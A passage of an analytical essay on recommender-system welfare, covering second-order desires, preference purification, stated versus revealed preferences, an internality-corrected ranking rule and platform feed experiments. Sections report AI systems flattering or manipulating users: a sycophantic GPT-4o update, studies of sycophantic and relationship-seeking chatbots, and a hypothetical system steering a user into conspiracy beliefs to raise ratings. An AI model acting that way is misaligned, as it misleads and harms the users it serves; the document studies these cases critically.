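The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. Wanting another video is a first-order desire. Wishing one didn't want it is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wanting to be free of the craving. According to Brown, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, and recommender systems hinder this because behaviour doesn't reveal what people endorse. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may want more like it, but she may also think such videos waste her time, hate the video, or have stopped scrolling to talk to her spouse.

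This criterion explains why Ruth's hour may differ from an identical hour spent by a colleague who despises herself for it. It is less clear why the second-order desire should always take priority. A man may wish he didn't enjoy celebrity gossip only because his friends sneer at it, and he might be happier if he gave up that wish and went on enjoying the gossip.

Regret seems better informed, since by the next morning Ruth has experienced both the pleasure and the tiredness. But by the time a user looks back, the feed may have changed what they value. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an invented example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he came to believe them. By his present standards, the first exposure is worth −100. Once it has converted him, he values each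 further exposure at +100. Over three rounds, a system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him, and afterwards he does not regret it.

Following Bob's original wishes would protect him here. But if he had believed the theories from the start, a recommender using the same rule would keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have outgrown them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for weighing a person's past, present and future standards. Each either rewarded influence that people might object to or was so cautious that in many settings it allowed only inaction.

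Measuring well-being, either by adding up how people feel at each moment or by asking how satisfied they are overall, avoids the choice between selves. Bernheim thinks this approach is intuitively appealing but faces serious conceptual difficulties. There is also a practical difficulty. Infante and colleagues point out that people judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever currently has their attention, so answers to a questionnaire that opens with screen time may suggest that screen time matters a great deal. People also care about things besides their mood. If Ruth stays up to follow an election and her side loses, the night will score badly, but she may be right to think it was worth staying up.

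### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many behavioural economists avoid picking between a person's conflicting judgements by asking what she would choose if she made no mistakes. The soda study did this with its "counterfactual normative consumer", who knows as much about nutrition as a dietitian and has perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call the method preference purification. They argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Economists have described the shell in detail but have not explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

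To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. There is no obvious reason to think SuperReasoner's choice would be unaffected by the cake's position. He might know everything about cake, and seeing it might still make him want it. If so, correcting every error in Joe's reasoning would not uncover a fixed preference about cake.

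They make the same point with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for such a large difference, so something seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are real. Consumers make one when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical electricity, since everyone can agree that the lower bill is better. Users of feeds make similar mistakes. A user who clicks on a headline about a cure that doesn't exist has made an error that anyone can check, and so has one who expects to stay ten minutes and stays an hour. But participants in the 2020 experiment failed to foresee only about $0.27 of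 the $1.09 of temptation. For the rest, no fact shows that Ruth should weigh her tiredness at 8 units rather than 4.8.

Bernheim and Rangel had answered this objection before it appeared, by arguing that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal underlying preferences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends their approach on the ground that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. This is a good reply as long as every choice counts. Infante and colleagues respond that once the analyst drops "suspect" choices, such as those made when something impaired a person's attention, this method purifies preferences too. Bernheim and Rangel can therefore do without hidden preferences only if they make no judgement about Ruth's hour or find some other reason to discount what she did at midnight.

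Another reply distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs only the structural kind. It treats a purified preference as a standard for judging a person's attitudes from outside, which doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside her head. This answers the psychological complaint but doesn't fully answer the practical one, because Ruth could make her attitudes consistent either by going to bed or by giving up the plan.

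The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a more modest claim. Infante and colleagues report his view that well-being does not consist of satisfying preferences, but that preferences are usually good evidence of well-being because people tend to know what is good for them. Preferences are weaker evidence when inattention, short-sightedness or addiction has shaped the choice. In a later exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

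For feeds, Hausman's version is the most useful of these replies because it requires the least. A designer needs only a reason to trust one of Ruth's choices less than another, and need not know her true preferences or even believe that she has any. Autoplay is a fairly good reason, since the next video starts without any decision from her, and the fact that it is midnight is a weaker one.

### What users say and what they do

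If behaviour is sometimes poor evidence, an alternative is to ask people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and at the same moment the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

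The table gives the effects of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
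| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Users barely preferred its tweets overall to those in the chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. The gap between engagement and stated preference is therefore clearest for politics, and the results don't support a general claim that people dislike what the algorithm shows them.

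Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want may therefore give them more of what they already agree with.

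The experiment can't show how large this effect would be on a real platform. It chose from only about 20 tweets per user, roughly half of them picked for engagement, and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Because the three-point scale produces many ties, the researchers also tried breaking them by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. This small change greatly reduced such hostility without giving users more tweets from their own side. In any case, preferring one's own side isn't necessarily an internality. If a reader knows what she is missing and doesn't want it, the harm to public debate is an externality, and changing the feed can't be justified as being for her own good.

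In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested recommendations based on what people would ideally like to read. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and the models then recommended one of the other ten. The main comparison used the 2,504 of the 6,488 participants for whom the "actual" and "ideal" models would have recommended different articles.

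| Result | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants were also willing to pay about a fifth more per month for the "ideal" service. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn people's ideals and that following them reduces clicks somewhat. Whether this made anyone better off depends on the criterion, because people enjoyed the "actual" recommendations more but later judged the "ideal" ones to be better. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and the "actual" model a paternity scandal, but the experiment didn't test whether the tips improved anyone's finances. Participants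 also had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, which wouldn't be true of a real feed.

A smaller study reached a more hopeful conclusion about political variety. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones but engaged with both about equally. The researchers counted a participant as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none.

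By this test, 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage had a gap. But the test was easy to meet, because ten coins spread over eight posts average only 1.25 per post. Kim and colleagues then interviewed 21 of the 34 and analysed 20 of the interviews. They deliberately left out the people without a gap, so the interviews can't show how common such gaps are.

In the interviews, participants arranged posts for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The feeds they made favoured credible sources and had about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. This doesn't really contradict the Twitter audit, because Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted more tweets like the one in front of them, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody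 else's feed should contain. People may sincerely value hearing from both sides and still not want most of the other side's tweets.

### Why asking is not enough

In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, both sets of preferences were answers to survey questions. Replacing "actually" with "ideally" in the question was often enough to change which article the system recommended. A platform that follows stated preferences therefore still has to choose which question to ask, and that choice brings back much of the disagreement between Ruth's plan at noon and her wishes at midnight.

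Answers about ideals can also be aspirational. The researcher who returned *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched had presumably intended to watch it when he ordered it. Other people may be reporting what they think a sensible person would say. Kim and colleagues had participants design feeds for fictional users partly to reduce the pressure to give such answers, but that made the answers less informative about what the participants wanted for themselves.

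People may also have no settled preference to report. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes that people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why, so replacing behaviour with self-reports would not solve the problem. It recommends combining the two with other signals, such as what people search for. Brown adds that a question can create the preference it seems to uncover. In one example, a dissatisfied lawyer may begin to want to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. The question may do her good, but her answer then depends partly on who asks and how.

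Chatbots show what can happen when a company trains a system on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

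Experiments suggest that other users also approve of sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In two further experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

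A thumbs-up is a stated preference, and people give it after seeing the answer, so it has some of the advantages of hindsight. But it comes too early to reflect what happens next. Someone who has just heard that her sister is entirely to blame can't yet know that the two of them won't speak for a month. If she never connects the silence with the advice, even a survey a month later will miss the harm. She is like the people in the key-pressing experiment, who didn't see how each choice affected their later earnings.

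Return visits would not necessarily correct the ratings. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and people can feel drawn to something they don't enjoy when they have it. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to chatbots that sought a personal relationship with them to different degrees. Over a month, the appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots faded, but signs of attachment to them and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. The month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. A company that tracked only return visits would have had no sign that these users were enjoying the chatbots less.

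## From an internality estimate to a ranking rule

A corrective tax raises the price of a drink by the harm that buyers overlook. Similarly, a platform could subtract the harm that viewers overlook from the score it uses to rank a video. The ranking rule below illustrates this idea and is not an established method. Its examples use invented numbers except where they draw on the 2020 screen-time experiment, which measured overuse but did not change anyone's feed.

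### The corrected score

For each item the platform could show a user, let

corrected score = V − b · m

V is what the item seems worth to her at the moment of watching, in cents, as inferred from her engagement. The internality per minute is b, and m is the number of minutes the platform expects her to spend because of the item.

Suppose a viewer values a ten-minute gossip compilation at 30 cents and a ten-minute woodworking lesson at 25 cents. An engagement ranking puts the gossip first. If she overlooks a cost of 1 cent a minute for the gossip and 0.2 cents a minute for the lesson, subtracting those costs gives corrected scores of 20 and 23 cents, which puts the lesson first.

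Engagement scores have no natural unit, so estimating V in cents requires a conversion. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) provide one in *The Value of Behavioral Policies* by calculating the price change that would alter behaviour as much as another intervention does. Messages that encourage households to save electricity cut consumption by 4.75 per cent on average, and a 1 per cent price rise cuts it by about 0.45 per cent, so the messages have about the same effect as an 11 per cent price rise. A platform could similarly give a random group of users a feed that scores one point higher on average. If they then spent 5 more minutes a day on it, the price response from the screen-time experiment (60 minutes for $2.68 an hour) would make that point worth about 22 cents per hour of viewing.

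The correction does nothing about errors in V. If V counts furious replies as interest, the remedy is to give replies less weight.

The minutes in m should include any further viewing the item leads to. A 20-second clip that keeps someone scrolling for another six minutes has an m of more than six. The platform could estimate this by withholding a type of clip from some users at random and comparing the length of their visits with that of other users.

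The hardest term to estimate is b, which has to differ between items for the ranking to improve. To measure it, a platform could ask some users each morning which kinds of video they want that evening and then show them what they chose, while other users choose in the evening. If people choose gossip less often in the morning than in the evening, and charging 1 cent a minute would reduce evening choices of gossip by the same amount, then b for gossip is 1 cent a minute.

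Using a single b for all content penalises a ten-minute lesson ten times as heavily as a one-minute clip, although ten clips would take just as long. Comparing items by their value per minute avoids this, but subtracting the same b from every item leaves their order unchanged, so the platform has a reason to end the session sooner but not to reorder its items.

### What an hour of overuse costs

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add 48 minutes a day to social media use and cost each user $4.62 over three weeks. Forty-eight minutes a day for three weeks is 16.8 hours, so the loss averages $0.275 per excess hour. With linear demand and a constant internality, the marginal loss is twice the average, or $0.55 an hour.

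Allcott and colleagues' original estimate of temptation was $1.09 an hour, about double the figure based on 48 minutes a day. The estimates differ because the 48 minutes include the long-run effect of habit, while the $4.62 covers only the 24.3 minutes a day that time limits removed at first. Over three weeks, those minutes add up to 8.5 hours. Dividing $4.62 by 8.5 gives $0.54, and doubling that gives about $1.09.

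The right starting point is therefore $1.09 an hour, or 1.8 cents a minute. Habit may raise it. By the paper's estimates, an extra hour today leads to about 0.96 further hours later, each with its own $1.09 of uncounted cost. If users ignored this entirely, and if a stronger habit had no direct effect on their welfare, the full cost of the extra hour would be about $2.14. But the experiment could not measure that direct effect, so $2.14 is only a rough guide to how much the $1.09 might leave out.

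Other ways of estimating temptation gave between about $1 and $3 an hour. Under the soda tax gain formula, a correction of $1.09 would deliver about 60 per cent of the possible benefit if the true value were $3. But if the true value were $1, a correction of $3 would do three times as much harm as the right correction would do good. A platform that is unsure should therefore start near the bottom of the range.

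### The same correction for different users

Suppose a correction t reduces everyone's use by the same amount. Anyone whose internality b is less than half of t ends up worse off, because the gain, s(bt − t²/2), is negative for them.

When users respond equally to a correction, each user's minutes of overuse are also proportional to her internality, so we can use minutes instead of dollars as the scale. A correction of 48 minutes reduces everyone's use by 48 minutes a day. The table compares its effect on three users with the effect of a correction fitted to each of them. Gains are scaled so that the user who overuses by 48 minutes has a gain of 100.

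| Overuse, minutes a day | Gain from a correction of 48 | Gain from a fitted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −79 | 1 |
| 48 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 317 | 434 |

A correction of 48 minutes takes away 43 minutes that the user at 5 minutes would have approved of in advance. The user at 100 gains a good deal but still overuses the service by 52 minutes. The three users gain in total, but the user at 5 loses even though she was barely overusing the service. A user loses from the correction if self-control problems add less than 24 minutes to her use. In the screen-time experiment, these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, so at least that share would lose.

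Real users would differ in how much they respond to a new ranking. Someone who watches whatever appears at midnight may hardly react, while someone with good self-control may notice that the feed has become dull and leave. As with the soda tax, the best uniform correction depends most on the people who respond most, so it could be well below the simple average across users if the heaviest overusers respond least.

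Warning labels show how this can go wrong. In *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) had people choose between sugary drinks and sugar-free drinks with similar flavours, first without labels and then, for most participants, with one of three health or nutrition labels. The labels reduced demand for sugary drinks, but more so among people who were less biased to begin with. In the paper's model, the labels slightly raised total welfare when the drinks were untaxed and lowered it when they were already taxed at the optimal rate. Graphic warnings reduced demand more than an enlarged nutrition label did but produced less welfare.

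These estimates of bias use the same survey method as the soda study and share its weakness, but the reasoning still applies to feeds. A platform that reports how many minutes a new ranking saved has not shown that it saved them for the right people.

### Personal corrections and noisy estimates

A recommender system already makes separate predictions for each user, so it could also give each user her own correction. The obvious evidence for setting it is the time limit she chooses, her answers about how much she wants to use the service, and the gap between her morning and evening choices. All of these are noisy. For example, she may set a tight limit because she has exams that week, or no limit because she never found the setting.

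Suppose overuse averages 48 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 40 between users, and that the platform's estimate for each user has a random error with a standard deviation of 60. Acting on the raw estimates would mean large corrections for many people who do not need them. A better rule moves each estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

correction = average + k × (estimate − average)

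k = D²/(D² + N²)

D is the standard deviation of true overuse, and N is the standard deviation of the error. Here k is 1,600/5,200, or about 0.31. A user whose estimate is 100 minutes gets a correction of 64 minutes, and one whose estimate is 5 minutes gets a correction of 35 minutes. If users respond equally and the errors are unrelated to true overuse, the average gains are as follows.

| Correction | Average gain (uniform = 100) |
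|---|---|
| 48 for everyone | 100 |
| Each user's raw estimate | 13 |
| Each user's shrunken estimate | 121 |
| Each user's true overuse | 169 |

Raw personal estimates beat a uniform correction only when N is smaller than D. Shrunken estimates do at least as well as a uniform correction at any level of noise, because k falls towards zero as the estimates become less informative. As the platform learns more about a user, k rises towards one. The same method works for items. The b for a new video with a dozen survey answers should stay close to the average for its type until more answers arrive.

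Shrinkage does not correct systematic errors. If the heaviest overusers tend to deny having a problem, a system based on their answers will adjust too little for their overuse, however much data it collects. Allcott and colleagues favour tools that let people choose how much support they need over broad, uniform measures. Such tools use information that the platform lacks, but they work best for people who know they have a problem.

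### Ranking compared with taxing

A tax of $1.09 an hour on social media would apply equally to time spent looking at a sister's photographs and time spent reading an argument between strangers. A ranking rule can treat the two differently, and can rank the same argument differently at noon and at midnight. It also takes no money from users, so it avoids the burden a soda tax puts on poorer households, but it raises no revenue to compensate people it makes worse off.

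The main advantage of a tax is that people who want the good enough can still pay for it. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to watch a video. It seems worth between 0 and 20 cents more to them than their next-best option, with values spread evenly over that range, and each person overlooks 5 cents of harm. A tax of 5 cents deters the 25 people who value the video least. Each gives up 2.5 cents of apparent value on average and avoids 5 cents of harm, for a total gain of 62.5 cents. If the platform instead hides the video from 25 people at random, each gives up 10 cents of apparent value on average and avoids 5 cents of harm, for a total loss of 125 cents.

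A platform can use predictions of V to decide whom to hide a video from. If its predictions are perfect, it will hide this video from the same 25 people and match the tax's effect without charging anybody. The less accurate its predictions, the more often it will remove something that a user would have paid to keep. A search box helps, since anyone who badly wants the video can look for it. But searching takes effort, which can't be returned to users as tax revenue can.

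Users can also see a tax on their bill, work out what it costs them, and complain. But when a platform demotes a friend's post, the user doesn't see it and cannot tell whether it was demoted or never written.

Ranking changes may also be too weak to replace a tax or subsidy. List and colleagues compared nudges, such as reminders and information, with price changes, using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccines, electricity and water. Nudges changed behaviour more cheaply in all five markets. But in every market except cigarettes, the best tax or subsidy produced a larger total gain, about seven times as large for electricity. None of these studies covered feeds, and reordering a feed may well affect behaviour more than reminders or information do.

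The same conversion into prices shows whether a ranking change is strong enough. A new ranking that cuts use by 6 minutes a day reduces use as much as a price of 27 cents an hour, a quarter of the $1.09 correction. If it removes the minutes users value least, as a price would, it delivers about 44 per cent of the possible gain.

### Where the saved time goes

A correction helps less if users take their late hour to another app. Let d be the share of the saved time that moves there and b′ the internality per minute of using it. The correction should then be

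b − d · b′

In the screen-time experiment, the limits shifted 12 minutes a day to other apps, roughly half the time they removed. If the other apps had the same internality, the right correction would be half of $1.09. If they had none, it would still be $1.09. If their internality were $3 an hour, the correction would be negative, and the platform would do better to keep the user than to send her away.

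The share of use that moves elsewhere also depends on how use is reduced. The payments in the same experiment cut use by far more than the limits did, yet Allcott and colleagues found no detectable shift to other apps under the payments. Participants also reported spending 4 more minutes a day on the same services on other devices under the limits, and 8 fewer under the payments. The researchers do not explain this difference, so a platform could not assume that a new ranking would shift use in the same way as either.

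Anwar and colleagues allow for what the user would otherwise do by calculating the expected benefit of recommending an item as

P × (benefit of the item) + (1 − P) × (benefit of the alternative)

where P is the chance that she picks the item. In their model, choosing the item with the highest expected benefit each time is also the best strategy over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative is available to her at that moment.

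In the earlier example, the gossip has a corrected score of 20 and the woodworking lesson has one of 23. She might pick the gossip 90 per cent of the time when it is offered, and the lesson 20 per cent. When she turns down the item, she might use a gambling app that leaves her 5 cents worse off, or get sleep worth 30 cents.

| Recommendation | Alternative is gambling | Alternative is sleep |
|---|---|---|
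| Gossip | 17.5 | 21 |
| Woodworking | 0.6 | 28.6 |
| Nothing | −5 | 30 |

The gossip is the best choice if she would otherwise gamble and the worst if she would otherwise sleep. The lesson has the higher corrected score but is never the best recommendation here. A platform rarely knows what she would otherwise do, though the time of day would give it some idea.

### Penalising features instead of minutes

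A ranking rule should penalize addictive features rather than minutes of viewing, just as the best soda tax falls on the sugar rather than the liquid. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues define an addictive feature as one that people use in the moment but would choose in advance to do without. A merely engaging feature also lengthens visits, but people would choose in advance to keep it.

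Suppose again that one-third of viewing carries an internality of $3.27 an hour and the rest carries none. If both kinds of viewing respond equally and independently to a penalty, a $3.27 penalty on only the harmful third yields three times the gain of a $1.09 penalty on all viewing. The targeted penalty spares the other two-thirds, where a penalty would only do harm.

A platform could therefore replace predicted minutes in the corrected score with predicted unwanted minutes, such as those autoplay adds after a user's planned bedtime. To test a cliffhanger, it could compare viewers who see it with viewers who see a version that resolves the story, and ask both groups the next day whether they want more videos like the one they saw. If the cliffhanger adds viewing that people would not choose again, the penalty should apply to the cliffhanger, not to long videos in general.

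This approach needs more evidence than a penalty on time does, and a wrong guess about which feature is harmful could remove something people like. If a platform cannot tell compulsive viewing from enthusiastic viewing, the average internality is little reason to demote either.

### When the criterion itself is uncertain

All these corrections assume that what people want in advance is the right standard. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, study how to set policy when that is uncertain. They treat a person's conflicting judgements much as economists treat different people with conflicting interests, and give each judgement a weight.

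Let ψ (psi) be the probability that what someone wants in the moment is what is good for her. If a planner can settle on one value and is neutral about risk, the best correction is

(1 − ψ) × internality

With ψ at 0.25, the $1.09 becomes $0.82. A planner certain that the advance judgement is right uses the full $1.09, and one certain that it is wrong uses zero.

Often the planner has no good basis for a single probability and can say only that ψ lies, for example, between 0.1 and 0.6. Naik and Reck consider a cautious planner who judges each policy by the weights in that range that give the lowest estimate of the person's welfare. The correction then moves towards whichever judgement implies that she is worse off.

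Ruth, the nurse who scrolls at midnight, values her hour at 1.2 units at midnight and −2 at noon. The noon judgement is bleaker, so the cautious planner gives it as much weight as the range allows by setting ψ at 0.1, and the correction is 0.9 × $1.09, or $0.98. But suppose temptation at midnight mainly makes an evening without her phone feel miserable. Her midnight judgement may then be the bleaker one, even though the internality of an extra hour is still $1.09. If it is, the cautious planner sets ψ at 0.6, and the correction drops to 0.4 × $1.09, or $0.44.

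Caution about welfare therefore does not always mean a smaller correction. It depends on whether Ruth is better off by her midnight standards than by her noon standards, and we cannot tell that from her choices. Naik and Reck compare this to the old problem of deciding whether one person is happier than another, and they do not claim to have solved it.

Some policies avoid the problem because they are best under every plausible judgement. Naik and Reck's clearest example is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. Opting out takes effort, and the planner may not know whether people's reluctance to do it reflects a real burden or a bias. If the planner knows what someone would pick when choosing actively, making that option the default is best either way. A bad default meant to force an active choice can look equally good, but only to a planner who gives the effort of opting out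 no weight.

For a feed, this is a reason to begin with changes that do not depend on choosing between noon and midnight. A headline about a cure that does not exist is useless to Ruth at either hour, so the feed can demote it without estimating ψ. Starting her on the mix of cooking and arguments she picks when asked is nearly as safe, as long as she can easily change it. Naik and Reck suggest, without working out the details, that a good default may leave so little disagreement between a person's judgements that the best corrective tax is small or zero. If so, a penalty on Ruth's remaining minutes might have little to correct.

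## What happened when feeds departed from engagement

No platform appears to have ranked its feed by subtracting an estimated internality. Several platforms and outside researchers have changed real feeds in other ways that gave up some predicted engagement. These trials are good evidence of how such changes affect platform use, but few measured whether users ended up better off.

Most of the older results come from company experiments between 2012 and 2022. Cunningham and colleagues collected them from leaked documents, published research and press reports for their 2024 workshop paper. Many of the experiments use a holdout, a random group of users who don't receive a change, so that the platform can compare them with everyone else.

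### Chronological feeds

The simplest alternative to ranking posts by engagement is to show the newest first. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on such a feed for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, and the difference persisted. The public results show effects in the same direction.

| Platform | Duration | Effect of a chronological or nearly chronological feed |
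|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These trials compared chronological feeds with the platform's full ranking, which included penalties for low-quality posts as well as engagement predictions. Most of the chronological feeds also kept some quality filters. The trials therefore show the effect of losing the whole ranking and cannot isolate the effect of the engagement predictions.

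In the 2020 trials, switching to a chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The usual difference on Facebook may be smaller. Researchers quoted by University College Dublin point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to its standard feed around the 2020 election to show less untrustworthy news, so for part of the trial the comparison feed contained less of it than normal.

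The 2020 trials measured platform use and political outcomes, not welfare. The hypotheses listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* are about polarization, campaign knowledge and political participation. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, changing people's feeds for three months altered what they saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably affect their attitudes.

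A chronological feed that cuts Facebook use by 20 per cent comes close to the 22 per cent cut that participants in the 2020 screen-time experiment wanted on average, but it takes no account of which minutes people would rather have back. A user might miss photographs she wanted to see from her sister because a news site has posted forty times since. The extra time people spend on the engagement feed doesn't show that it is better for them either, since the Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues barely preferred its posts to the newest ones.

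### Demoting low-quality posts

A more selective change is to keep the engagement ranking and lower the scores of certain posts. YouTube did this to videos that its software labelled as tabloid-style or "trashy". Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 per cent less. By three months the loss had disappeared, and they later watched more than the holdout group.

Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment. For a random group of users, it removed many of the quality terms from the ranking, most importantly those that penalised clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

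The two results fit together well, but both are partly second-hand. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, as quoted in a 2017 book, and the two-year Facebook result comes from a journalist's 2023 book. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the size of either later change. Staff at the workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality score raise long-term retention, which makes the results more credible.

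Neither trial measured welfare, but the delayed response is what one would expect if clickbait disappoints people and they gradually learn to visit less. Users can tell when an article doesn't live up to its headline, and retention will eventually reflect that. But the same data might never show a harm that users don't connect with the feed, such as slightly worse sleep.

### Asking users about single posts

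Surveys about single posts get closer to what people want than clicks do, but platforms have to predict nearly all of the answers. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers users actually gave. At that correlation, a post whose predicted answer is one standard deviation above average has an expected answer only 0.2 standard deviations above average. If the answers follow a bell curve, picking the best of 20 posts by this prediction improves the expected answer by about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 1.87 for perfect predictions.

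The wording of the questions matters too. Several participants had got quite different results when they asked users whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would anger other people. Most people answer four or five on five-point scales, so asking whether a post was worth their time hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

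Facebook has tested such signals in its ranking at least twice. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, which reduced views of misinformation by 12 per cent. That mostly benefits public debate. In 2022 it tried a model that predicts dislike, trained partly on taps of the cross that removes a post from the feed. Users' ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and highly viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. The second test at least measured a stated preference, although people gave it post by post and soon after reading.

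It is less clear whether survey-based ranking also keeps people coming back. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

Platforms have made little of what they have done since 2024 public, though X has published code. X has cut the weight on predicted replies since 2023 and has recently raised the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested". Both changes move away from rewarding every reaction, but the code does not show how they affected usage or users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) has proposed that platforms disclose the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, which would help fill this gap.

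*Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, an article in WIRED, describes a project in which researchers from six universities had worked with Meta employees for two years. They planned to change the ranking for Facebook users who volunteered, so that it responded to those users' feedback over several months. This would be a much better test of stated preferences than a survey about ten tweets, but the group does not appear to have published any results by December 2026.

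### Five rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent trial so far. The trial covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the top few dozen posts each time they opened a feed and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. A control group kept each platform's own ranking, with the same short delay.

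The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of five rankings:

- **Bridging** moved up posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Bridging, less toxic** did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict expectations about Democrats and Republicans.
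- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both sides.
- **Added news** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

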